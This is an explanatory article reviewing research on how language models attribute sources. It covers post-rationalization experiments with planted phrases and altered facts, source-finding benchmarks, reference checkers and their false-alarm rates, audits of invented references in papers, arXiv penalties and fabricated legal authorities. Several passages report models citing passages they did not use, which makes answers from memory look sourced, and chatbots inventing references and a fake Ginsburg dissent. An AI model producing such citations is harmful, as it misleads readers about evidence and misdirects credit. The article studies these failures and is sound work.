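A fair comparison would also have to account for what the model knows. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-4o could almost never name a rarely cited paper's authors, so it would miss most wrong names on such papers because it doesn't know the right ones. Researchers could use only papers whose author and main finding the model can state when asked separately, as Kumar and Chopra kept only the questions their models could answer. Each question would then have three versions. One would credit Varga's finding to Holm, another would credit Varga with the opposite finding, and the third would be correct, so that a model that objected to everything wouldn't get a perfect score.

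The two errors would also have to be equally plausible. "Street lighting doubles moth visits" sounds wrong to anyone who knows a little ecology, but no one could tell from Petra Holm's name that she didn't do the study.

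## Search tools and citation checkers

A chatbot with a search tool can look up who found that street lighting keeps moths off clover instead of relying on memory. This prevents many errors, but a wrong source can still enter at several points.

Suppose a user asks whether street lighting affects moths. The model writes a query, and a search engine returns passage 1 from Varga's paper, passage 2 from Petra Holm's review of it and passage 3 from an article on bats. The model writes "Street lighting cuts moth visits to clover by a third [1]" and later expands the marker into a full reference. If the search had missed Varga's paper, the model might have credited Holm with the finding. Even with both passages, it could have cited the review instead or typed [3] by mistake. It could also have written the sentence from memory and added a plausible marker, or chosen the right marker and then given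 the wrong year in the reference.

Research agents add steps, because one model often takes notes and another writes the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes how several such systems keep track of sources. In one, each sentence of the notes has its own marker. In another, each note has one list of sources, so a note based on both Varga and Holm doesn't show which counted the moths. Researchers tracing errors through the second system have to credit every sentence in a note with every source on its list, which hides some wrong citations.

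### Existence, support and use

We can ask whether the cited source exists, whether it supports the sentence, and whether the model used it to write the sentence. Models that can search cite nonexistent sources much less often, though they still invent some web addresses even when they have real search results. Rashkin and colleagues' "According to P" test measures whether the source supports the sentence. This matters especially for commercial legal research tools and medical answers, which later sections cover.

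Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, also asked whether the model used the document it cited. They call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. In one of their examples, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin. Document 1 says that Berlin is the capital, and document 2 says that it has the best nightlife. Citing document 2 would be wrong because it doesn't support the answer. Document 1 does support it, but citing it is still unfaithful if the model answered from memory and then looked for a document that agreed, which they call post-rationalization. Readers can't detect this because the answer looks the same either way.

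Unfaithful citations aren't always harmful. A passage that supports a claim is evidence for it regardless of how the model produced the claim, and human authors also look for references after writing. These citations are most dangerous when what the model learned in training conflicts with the source. If a model gives last year's tax rate from its training data and cites a page that lists this year's, the citation makes an outdated answer look current.

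### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to cite documents. The model answered questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short phrase the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage and asked again. The phrase alone isn't evidence, so adding it shouldn't make the model cite that passage.

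When a new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage came from a random document, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. According to the abstract, models post-rationalize up to 57% of citations, but the experiment measured only how often the model cited a passage with the phrase planted in it. The model may well have used the passages it cited in its original answers.

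Khurana and colleagues, in their paper on AuthorityBench, wrongly attribute this figure to *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026), which mentions post-rationalized citations only in passing and does not report the figure. Khurana and colleagues also present it as a finding about retrieval systems in general, although it comes from one model. A database lookup would not catch the misattribution, because *FACTUM* is a real paper about bad citations.

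Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and required exactly one citation per sentence. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

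They also measured how often the model cited each passage without the planted words:

$$\text{effect}=P(\text{cite}\mid\text{planted})-P(\text{cite}\mid\text{not planted}).$$

The second term is zero for relevant but uncited passages. The effect was 14.0% on the question collection that Wallat and colleagues used, 9.1% and 14.8% on two other Wikipedia-based collections, and 2.9% on web pages.

The subtraction matters for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. After planting, the model cited 79–90% of them somewhere in its answer, but it had cited all of them before, because the researchers had chosen only passages it had cited. When they counted only citations for the sentence in question, the effect was 11–20%.

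The control is zero in that condition, so it can't explain why Wallat and colleagues found 57% and Khan and Bhuyan found 14%. Part of the gap arises because Wallat and colleagues counted only answers that repeat the phrase. In Khan and Bhuyan's data, 60–74% of answers repeated the phrase even when it wasn't planted, so the same rule would raise their 14% to about 19–23% at most. Command R+ could also cite several passages for one phrase, so it could add the altered passage without dropping the right one. The two studies also tested different models.

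Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. Two moved their citations about as often as the original model, and one did so slightly more often. The study could reliably detect a difference of about seven points, so it rules out a large improvement. All the models received the same five passages, so the study didn't test how well the agents choose their own sources.

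### Changing a fact in the passages

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether models use the passages they retrieve. They chose a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. The model had relied on the passages if it gave the false number, and on memory if it repeated the original. When they changed the date of *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, Qwen2.5-7B still wrote 1977 and cited three passages.

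| Model | Claims from memory | Share of these with a citation | Share of claims from passages with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four larger models added citations to claims from memory about as often as to claims from the passages, so a citation is almost no evidence that the model used the source.

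The rates in the first column depend on how implausible the false number is. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the researchers moved a date by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved it by more than a century. Rejecting an absurd date is sensible, so the smaller changes probably give a better estimate. In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B responded even better by reporting the false number but warning that the source seemed to be wrong.

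An earlier version of the experiment changed the passages but not their titles, so a model could copy "2016" from a title and appear to have remembered it. Correcting this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

Abbas and colleagues then tried to identify which claims came from memory, using software that checks whether a passage supports a sentence, but it did no better than chance. They argue that such checks can't work because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it wrote. That is plausible for ordinary text, but it doesn't explain this result. The researchers had removed the original number from every passage, so a claim from memory always contradicted the passage it cited. A careful reader would have noticed that the passage had 1952 where the answer had 1977. The experiment mainly shows that these small checkers fail to detect wrong numbers.

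Their best detector compares the model's probabilities for the disputed number with and without the passages. It had an average AUC of about 0.79, but at most 45% of its warnings were correct. Its weakness is that it detects what the model had already learned. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the numbers without any passages, yet it followed the altered passages for 191 of them.

Citing and answering may be partly separate processes. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one of similar structure. According to Abbas and colleagues' summary, van Dort and Heuss found that shallow cues drive the choice of citation while the model produces the answer in parallel.

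Dassen and colleagues looked for signs inside a model that a citation lacks support. Two small Llama models wrote reports from up to 15 documents, and a larger model classified 31% of the 3-billion-parameter model's citations and 19% of the 8-billion-parameter model's as unsupported. The researchers measured how strongly each model, as it produced a citation, drew on the documents and on the layers that store knowledge from training. Those layers tended to contribute more to correct citations, so a model that draws on knowledge from training isn't necessarily ignoring its sources. But only a third of the citations flagged by the best detector for the 8-billion-parameter model were unsupported.

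They also planted a false citation in the introduction of their own paper, citing Shakespeare's sonnets to support the claim that citations increase readers' trust. They admit the trick at the end of the paper.

### Finding the paper behind a claim

In *CiteME*, Press, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could find the right source. They took 130 excerpts from machine learning papers, hid the one reference in each and asked models to name the missing paper. One excerpt mentions a database of 10,297 conference papers without saying who assembled it. The researchers had removed every excerpt for which GPT-4o could name the missing paper from memory.

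Without search, three models scored 5.9–18.5% at their best settings. GPT-4o reached 35.3% with a tool that let it search for and read papers. Human experts with two minutes per excerpt scored 69.7%. In half of the GPT-4o failures the researchers analysed, the system misunderstood the excerpt and searched for the wrong thing.

*CiteGuard* (2025), which added a search of papers' full text, reached 68.1% with an open model, close to the human score of 69.7%. But the human score is a low estimate of the best possible score, because when a second group of experts tried the same excerpts, at least one of the two experts on each excerpt was right in 93% of cases.

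*ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced a newer test built from papers published in 2025. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 72.0% and GPT-5.4-mini 63.7%. These scores aren't comparable with those on CiteME, because the researchers kept only excerpts whose wording could lead a search engine to the right paper. Searching for the first eight meaningful words and taking the top result scored 35.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lower, at 32.8%, but more than half of its runs ended in an error. About two thirds of the runs that produced a choice were right.

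The researchers divide accuracy into two parts:

$$\text{accuracy}=P(\text{found})\times P(\text{chosen}\mid\text{found}).$$

A system that finds the right paper 80% of the time and chooses it in 90% of those cases scores 72% overall. Better search can't fix the cases where the system finds the right paper but doesn't choose it.

These tests also count a paper as wrong if it supports the claim but isn't the one the author cited. *ReCite* (2026) scored its own specialised agent both ways. The agent got 39.15 out of 100 when only the author's choice counted and 55.14 when other suitable papers counted too. General-purpose agents such as Claude Code did much worse. The lenient score suits a reader who wants evidence, but it is less suitable for deciding who deserves credit, because the 2024 paper that defines virtual water could count as correct in place of Allan's work.

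### News articles

In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025), Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism ran a similar test on news. They gave eight chatbots with search an excerpt from each of 200 articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search listed the original among its first three results. The chatbots were wrong on more than 60% of the 1,600 queries, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its answers.

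People rarely paste an excerpt into a chatbot to find out who published it. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC instead used ordinary questions about current events. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of them. The rate was 72% for Gemini and below 25% for each of the others. Both studies tested products that their makers have since replaced or updated, so the rates are a poor guide to today's chatbots.

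### Writing the reference after finding the paper

A model can find the right paper and still get the paper's details wrong. About half of the bibliographic entries that Rao and Callison-Burch collected contained an error, even though the prompt supplied the title and first author and the models searched the web for 97.4% of the entries. The table shows how often each field was right for famous papers from 2010–2022 and for papers from 2025–2026.

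| Field | Famous papers | Recent papers |
|---|---|---|
| First author | 97.3% | 79.8% |
| Title | 90.6% | 71.6% |
| Year | 98.7% | 67.0% |
| Venue | 97.4% | 67.0% |
| DOI | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Pages | 93.2% | 41.4% |

Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models still rely heavily on memory. Poor indexing of new papers probably matters too, since GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for those published in 2025 to 34.6% for those from 2026, although its training data ended before either group appeared. Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate than GPT-5, even though it typically consulted eight sources per entry and GPT-5 consulted 50.

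The researchers then added a tool that fetches publishers' records from bibliographic databases. When GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could call it while searching, the share of correct fields rose from 80.9% to 85.3%, but the models got wrong 4.8% of the fields they had previously got right. The tool helped most with issue numbers, volumes and pages, and hardly at all with first authors. It fixed about half of the missing fields but only 18% of the invented ones.

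Revising entries in a separate step worked better. Each model wrote an entry as before, a program looked up the record, and the model revised its entry to match. Across all three models, correct fields rose from 83.6% to 91.5% and fully correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%. The revision introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been correct. Most entries that described an entirely different paper stayed wrong.

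The comparison gives the separate step an advantage. According to the published algorithm, the program looked up each paper by the address or DOI in the benchmark's data, while models that called the tool themselves had to find these first. The same tool also supplied many of the records used as correct answers. Fetching a record is still clearly safer than asking a model to write one out, but a user who starts with only a title will probably gain less.

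### How a checker works

Other software checks references after someone has written them. CiteAudit, the system that Shi and colleagues built, works in stages:

1. A model reads the PDF and extracts each reference's title, authors, venue, year and identifier.
2. The program compares the reference with ones it has already verified and accepts it at once if the similarity is above 0.92.
3. Otherwise it searches the web, and another model compares the results with the reference field by field.
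4. If that check fails, the program looks in Google Scholar and publishers' records, then makes a final decision.

The shortcut in stage 2 could undermine CiteAudit's rule that every field must match, because a reference with one wrong coauthor may be more than 92% similar to the correct version. Despite the paper's subtitle, "You Cited It, But Did You Read It?", CiteAudit doesn't check whether a source supports the claim it's cited for.

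Shi and colleagues tested several checkers on references they had altered themselves and on references from real manuscripts.

| Checker | Real-world fakes caught | Real references flagged, real-world test | Real references flagged, artificial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 95.1% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.3% | 14.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.7% | 26.2% | 93.8% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 47.0% | 17.4% |
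| GPT-5.2 | 78.4% | 47.7% | 0.0% |

They argue that the artificial test is realistic because GPTZero caught the same share of fakes in it as in real manuscripts. But GPTZero's false alarm rate was almost three times as high on real manuscripts, and GPT-5.2's rose from zero to nearly half. A checker that looks flawless on artificial references may therefore be useless on real manuscripts.

### When most warnings are false

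CiteAudit's error rates look low, but fakes made up 14% of the references in the real-world test. Suppose that only one reference in 300 is invented. Among 30,000 references, 100 are invented and 29,900 are real. CiteAudit would catch about 95 of the invented ones and flag about 1,542 real ones, so only 95 of its 1,637 warnings, or 5.8%, would be right. In general, the share of correct warnings is

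$$\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f},$$

where p is the share of references that are fake, s is the share of fakes the checker catches, and f is the share of real references it flags. With p at 1/300, CiteAudit's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5.2% to about 0.3% for half of its warnings to be right.

A paper with 40 genuine references would get about two false alarms on average. If the errors are independent, 88% of such papers would get at least one. A conference that rejected every flagged paper would therefore reject mostly innocent authors. The organisers of ICLR 2026, a large AI conference, rejected hundreds of submissions for fabricated references. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) uses 807 references from 647 of those submissions to test checkers that identify which field of a reference is wrong. An editor can deal with a report that the third author is wrong much faster than with a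 report that the reference is fake.

A checker with many false alarms can still save work if a person reviews each warning before anyone acts on it. In the example, an editor would check 1,637 references instead of 30,000 and still find 95 of the 100 invented ones.

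## Non-existent references in the scientific literature

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) counts only the rise in untraceable references since chatbots appeared, because checkers give too many false alarms to count invented references one by one. It covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. Most of the papers were on three preprint servers, where researchers post work before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). The rest came from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles.

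### Counting the excess

Suppose 3 in every 1,000 references were untraceable in 2022 for ordinary reasons, such as misread titles, and 6 in every 1,000 are untraceable now. If the ordinary causes haven't changed, chatbots probably account for the extra 3, though nobody can tell which 3 they are.

Zhao and colleagues estimated this excess with a regression, which in simplified form is

$$U_{ijt}=\alpha+\epsilon_t+\gamma_j+\eta_{ijt}.$$

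U is 1 if reference i has no match and 0 if it has one. The journal or other venue named in the reference is j, the month is t, and η is random error. γ accounts for some venues being harder to trace than others. The excess, ε, is set to zero in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Multiplying a month's excess by the number of references that month gives the estimated number of non-existent references.

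| Collection | Excess rate, August 2025 | Non-existent references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The data end in August 2025. The researchers fitted an exponential curve and extended it to December, which gave an estimate of 146,932 non-existent references for the whole year. PubMed Central accounts for nearly two thirds of the August total, although the researchers checked only a tenth of its recent papers and must have scaled up the result. The SSRN rate of 1.91% is based on fewer references than it seems. At that rate, 767 non-existent references in August imply that only about 40,000 were checked, while SSRN papers contained an average of nearly 400,000 references a month. Most of the others probably had no title in the records, and the method can't check a reference without one.

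Zhao and colleagues call their total conservative, and their matching rules are lenient. Zhao, Wang and colleagues explain in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* that a title of at least ten letters or digits counts as real if a real title begins or ends with it. An invented paper called "Light pollution" would match any real title that starts with those words. For PubMed Central, they also dropped references to venues that had appeared fewer than ten times before 2023. This filter removes obscure foreign journals, but also most journals that a model has made up.

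Other errors push the estimate up. Some authors use chatbots to format their reference lists, and a chatbot may reword a real paper's title so much that it no longer matches. Databases also take time to index new works, which the newest papers are most likely to cite, though a final Google Scholar search should find most of these. The method compares only titles, so the total leaves out real papers credited to the wrong authors.

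The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Publication time could explain part of this delay in medical journals, but not the same delay on preprint servers, which usually post papers within days or weeks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that new search and research functions led more authors to use chatbots to find sources. Within arXiv, subfields with more AI-sounding abstracts tended to have more non-existent references, with a correlation of 0.44.

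### Newcomers and small teams

To see who cites non-existent works, Zhao and colleagues compared papers that had untraceable references with papers from the same field and month that had none. They estimate that last authors on papers with non-existent references had published about 62% fewer papers before 2023 on arXiv and bioRxiv, 73% fewer on SSRN and 27% fewer in PubMed Central. Single authors and small teams also had higher rates of non-existent references than large teams.

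By 2025, these authors were publishing about as much as the comparison group. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models have let inexperienced or careless researchers write many more papers. Some of this catching up was inevitable, because someone who started research in 2024 had no earlier papers to count. Comparing authors with equally short records before 2023 would be more convincing.

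Few of the affected papers have mostly untraceable references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references were untraceable rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were untraceable rose by only 0.1 points. The authors probably accepted a few bad suggestions along with many good ones.

### Famous names and names that match nobody

The method can't identify individual invented references, so Zhao and colleagues also had to estimate indirectly whom they credit. They gave each untraceable reference a probability of being invented,

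$$p_t=\frac{\epsilon_t}{\epsilon_t+u_0},$$

where u₀ is the share of references that were untraceable just before ChatGPT. If the excess is as large as u₀, half of the untraceable references are probably invented. Suppose that the authors named in untraceable references had written 10 papers each on average before ChatGPT, and that the average is now 15. The authors in the invented half must then average 20. This reasoning holds only if the ordinary untraceable references still name the same kinds of people as before.

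On arXiv, the names in invented references were 22.2% less likely than those in real ones to match any researcher with work on a similar subject. The researchers who did match had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those named in real references from the same field and month, and were somewhat more likely to have male names. An invented reference is therefore likely to use a name that appears often in the model's training data. This agrees with Zhong and colleagues' finding that models name authors most accurately when the paper is highly cited.

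Some of this prominence may come from the way the researchers matched names. They looked up each full name in Semantic Scholar and kept the papers whose subject was close to that of the citing paper. If a model invents a machine learning paper by "Wei Zhang", this method may combine the papers of several real machine learning researchers with that name and count them as the work of one very productive author. The same error can occur with real references, so it distorts the comparison only if invented references use common names more often. That seems likely, since a model is more likely to produce names that appear often in its training data.

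A match doesn't prove that the person exists either. *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) describes work by researchers at Samsung and the University of Warsaw on names that models repeatedly give to imaginary experts, such as Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. The researchers found 1,655 records under such names on Zenodo, a repository where anyone with a free account can obtain a real DOI. Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar index these authors without checking that they exist.

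In papers with untraceable references, the real references also favored prominent authors. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models recommended many of these too, which would redirect far more credit than the invented references do. However, they matched the comparison papers by field, date and length of reference list, but not by the authors' experience. Newcomers may cite mostly famous papers whether or not they use a chatbot. Comparing newcomers' reference lists from before and after 2022 would help separate the two explanations.

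### What moderators and reviewers let through

arXiv's moderators screen submissions but don't systematically check references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in such manuscripts were non-existent, several times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, the researchers estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references passed moderation, because arXiv accepts far more manuscripts than it rejects.

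They then checked the published versions in PubMed Central of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had untraceable references. An estimated 85.3% of the non-existent references were still there. This shows that journals rarely remove such references from the papers they publish, but it doesn't measure how often journals notice them. If an editor rejected a paper because of its references and no other journal took it, the paper never entered the sample.

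*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) reports that Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January because of fake references. Joe Shockman of Grounded AI, which sells a reference checker, told Naddaf and Quill that it flags about ten times as many problems in submissions as in published work. Shockman has a commercial interest, but his account suggests that publishers catch a large share of these problems before publication.

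Readers of well-known journals are only partly protected from non-existent references. Zhao and colleagues found that rates were lowest in the tenth of biomedical journals with the highest impact and highest in the bottom tenth. Among the tenths in between, rates varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear pattern.

### A second audit with a much lower rate

In the same month, Topaz, Roguin and colleagues published an audit of PubMed Central in *The Lancet*. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that they found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of about 2.5 million papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025, and to 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

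These rates are per paper, so comparing them with Zhao and colleagues' result takes a conversion. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), the audit checked 97.1 million references in 2,471,758 papers, or about 39.3 per paper. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, gives its rate for the last quarter of 2025 as 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The rate per reference is therefore about

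$$\frac{51.3}{10{,}000\times39.3}\approx0.013\%,$$

or 1 in 7,700. Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central was 0.27%, or 1 in 370. That is about 20 times as high, even though they measured it a few months earlier, when the problem was probably smaller.

The main reason is probably that the audit checked only references with a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives each article in its index, and excluded the 23% without one. A non-existent article has no such number, so an invented reference could enter the audit only if a person or program had attached a number to it. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suspects that publishers' matching software often attaches the number of a similar real article.

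A rough calculation shows that this could account for the whole gap. At Zhao and colleagues' rate, 270 of every 100,000 references do not exist. The audit would check about 77,000 of these references and find 10 fabricated ones. The other 260 would have to be among the 23,000 references without an identifier, so about 1.1% of that group would be non-existent. That rate is believable because invented articles are most likely to end up in that group. Applying Zhao and colleagues' method separately to references with and without identifiers would test this explanation.

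The two studies also count different things. The audit counted a reference as fabricated only if it passed several filters against false alarms and had no match in four databases. It used AI to separate fabricated references from those with informally shortened titles, which Zhao and colleagues' method may count as non-existent. About 91% of the references it labeled as fabricated really were. But Practical Neurology notes that the researchers didn't measure recall, the share of all fabricated references that the audit found.

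A third count suggests that the audit's rate is too low. With Grounded AI, Naddaf and Quill analyzed about 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. The company's software ranked them by risk, and *Nature*'s journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of these, 65 cited at least one work that didn't seem to exist. That is 1.6% of the sample, compared with the audit's 0.2% of papers (1 in 458) for the same year. If the rate holds for all of the about 7 million publications from 2025, more than 110,000 are affected. The true share is probably higher, because the journalists checked only 100 publications. But their sample covered every field, not just medicine, which may explain part of the difference from the audit.

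### Conferences on language and AI

Researchers who study language models also cite works that don't exist. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from three major series of computational linguistics conferences and found 295 with at least one such reference. The number rose from 20 papers in 2024 (0.28%) to 275 in 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP, the last of the 2025 conferences, the share was 3.7%.

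The researchers' software flagged 2,950 papers, which they checked by hand. Only 5% of the papers with one suspicious reference contained a non-existent one, compared with 61% of those with four. Misread text often causes one false alarm in a paper but rarely several. The researchers looked only at references that mentioned arXiv or a computational linguistics conference, so they probably missed many non-existent ones. They counted a reference as non-existent if at least two important details, such as the title and authors, matched no reliable source, so their definition also covers some composite references.

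Xu and colleagues found a smaller increase at AI and computer security conferences. On average, 0.89% of papers from 2020–2024 had an invalid reference, compared with 1.61% in 2025. Since ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022, some of the earlier cases must have had other causes.

Xu and colleagues also surveyed researchers about how they check references and received 94 valid responses. Of the authors, 41.5% admitted to copying ready-made bibliographic entries without checking them. Among reviewers, 76.7% said they don't check references thoroughly. Three quarters of all respondents thought peer review was ineffective at catching citation errors. With so few respondents, these percentages could easily be off by ten points, and people with an interest in citations may have been more likely to reply.

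Reviewers have a good excuse for missing non-existent references, because checking is slow. Sixteen people took about a month to examine the 2,530 references that Xu and colleagues' software flagged. An author can also cite a non-existent work without using a chatbot, by copying the reference from elsewhere. Sakai and colleagues point out that Google Scholar and reference managers may already contain the false entry.

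### Errors before language models

Human authors have long made many mistakes in references. The *Lancet* letter cites systematic reviews that found errors in about one in four references in medical journals. That is roughly 90 times the rate that Zhao and colleagues estimate for non-existent references in PubMed Central.

The two rates describe very different problems, because readers can usually still find a paper when its reference contains a mistake, but they can't find a work that doesn't exist. Naddaf and Quill list misspelled names and wrong years, journal titles or DOIs as typical human errors. Retraction Watch, for example, gives the audit's total as 4,406 instead of 4,046, apparently because someone swapped two digits, but readers can easily find the audit and correct the number.

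Human authors also made more serious errors. They cited real papers for claims the papers don't make, and they often copied references without reading the originals. Xu and colleagues mention an estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that authors copied a substantial fraction of citations from other papers. Early studies of citations also found a few references to works that did not exist. Chatbots have made such references much more common, and they make the other errors too.

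### arXiv's penalties

In May 2026, 404 Media reported that arXiv would ban authors for a year if they submitted obviously AI-generated work. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, had announced the policy on X. As Tay explains, the ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as hallucinated references, that the authors failed to check a model's output. After the ban ends, a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before they can post them on arXiv.

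arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, later described a milder version to CERN Courier (2026). Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after a year, and only some of them have to submit peer-reviewed work, typically three papers. arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible. If a collaboration has thousands of members, it expects the collaboration to identify and punish whoever posted the paper.

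Strict enforcement would affect many people. Zhao and colleagues estimated 3,353 non-existent references on arXiv in August 2025. Even if each affected paper had ten, more than 300 papers that month would have broken the rule. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale.

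A non-existent reference is strong evidence that nobody checked it, but weaker evidence that a chatbot wrote it, since the authors may have copied it from another paper. Sakai and colleagues therefore argue that such a reference alone shouldn't lead to immediate penalties. They would prefer authors to have tools for checking references before submission.

arXiv has also limited how much each person can submit. Gault (2026) reports that since October 2026 researchers can send in only two papers a month. Submissions had nearly doubled in two years, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. The limit isn't aimed at references, but it may reduce the number of bad ones if Zhao and colleagues are right that the authors responsible now write many more papers.

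### Does a bad reference discredit a paper?

Some academics consider these penalties excessive. In Grove's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* (2026), the economist Jim Miller compares an AI-generated reference to driving 3 miles an hour over the speed limit. Eric Rasmusen, another economist, argues that a referencing mistake hardly matters if the discovery is correct. But David Sanders, a biologist who works on research integrity, asks how anyone can trust authors to scrutinize their data if they don't check their references.

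Miller and Rasmusen are right that a proof or an experiment can be sound even if the paper has a false reference. But Sanders treats the reference as a sign of carelessness, and some evidence supports this. arXiv's moderators don't check reference lists, yet the manuscripts they reject have far more non-existent references than those they accept. This suggests that bad references often accompany other faults, though it doesn't show that any particular paper is unreliable.

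The objection is much weaker for review articles, because the studies they cite are their evidence. Naddaf and Quill report that the ethicists David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini regard invented references in reviews as fabricated data if they directly support the conclusions. In the *Lancet* audit, the rate was 57% higher for reviews than for other papers. In a paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were invented and attributed to real urologists.

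Two former medical journal editors, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, want journals to retract every paper with a hallucinated reference. Maxim Topaz, who led the audit, told Retraction Watch that a correction may be more proportionate when one or two invented references are incidental to the findings. In the audit, 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers had only one or two such references. Retracting them all would probably remove many sound results, so it seems fairer to judge each reference by its role in the paper.

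Miller also argues that hallucinated references are so obviously wrong that they don't damage the literature. The evidence is against him. Most of the hallucinated references in bioRxiv preprints remained in the published versions, and Zhao and colleagues also found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that appear only in other papers' reference lists. Miller has a stronger case when he says that citing a real paper for something it doesn't say is much worse. Zhao and colleagues think this is more common, and it is harder to detect.

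He predicts that hallucinated references will disappear within years or even months. Their rate was still rising when the *Lancet* audit ended in February 2026, though more slowly, from 51.3 per 10,000 papers in late 2025 to 56.9 in early 2026. Better tools could still make his prediction come true. Tay checked 100 references from two academic search tools and found some wrong details but no invented works.

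Even if a bad reference leaves a paper's conclusions intact, it can deprive someone of credit. In early 2026, Google Scholar notified the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac that a paper in a dental journal had cited him, but he didn't recognise the cited work. Naddaf and Quill report that the reference had a title similar to that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but it listed the journal as *Nature* and its DOI didn't lead to his preprint. One of the dental paper's co-authors said that the reference came from a chatbot's suggestion and didn't affect the conclusions. Cabanac reported the error on a public review site in January, and in March the journal corrected the reference to cite his preprint.

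## False authorities in legal research and court filings

In countries that follow precedent, a legal rule may bind a judge only because of which court laid it down, whereas a scientific finding is equally true whoever discovered it. A federal trial judge in Mississippi has to follow the Supreme Court and the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for her region, but she is free to disagree with a trial judge in California, however good that judge's reasoning is.

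It also matters which judge wrote a passage. The majority opinion, usually written by one judge, becomes precedent, but a dissent by a judge who disagrees doesn't. In 2023 ChatGPT produced a fake dissent by Ruth Bader Ginsburg in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage. She had joined the majority, which won five to four, so the case would have gone the other way if she had dissented.

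### Naming the judge

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested how accurately language models answer questions about American case law. They drew 5,000 decisions from each of the three levels of federal courts and questioned GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 about them, without giving the models access to outside sources. Newer models have long since replaced these four.

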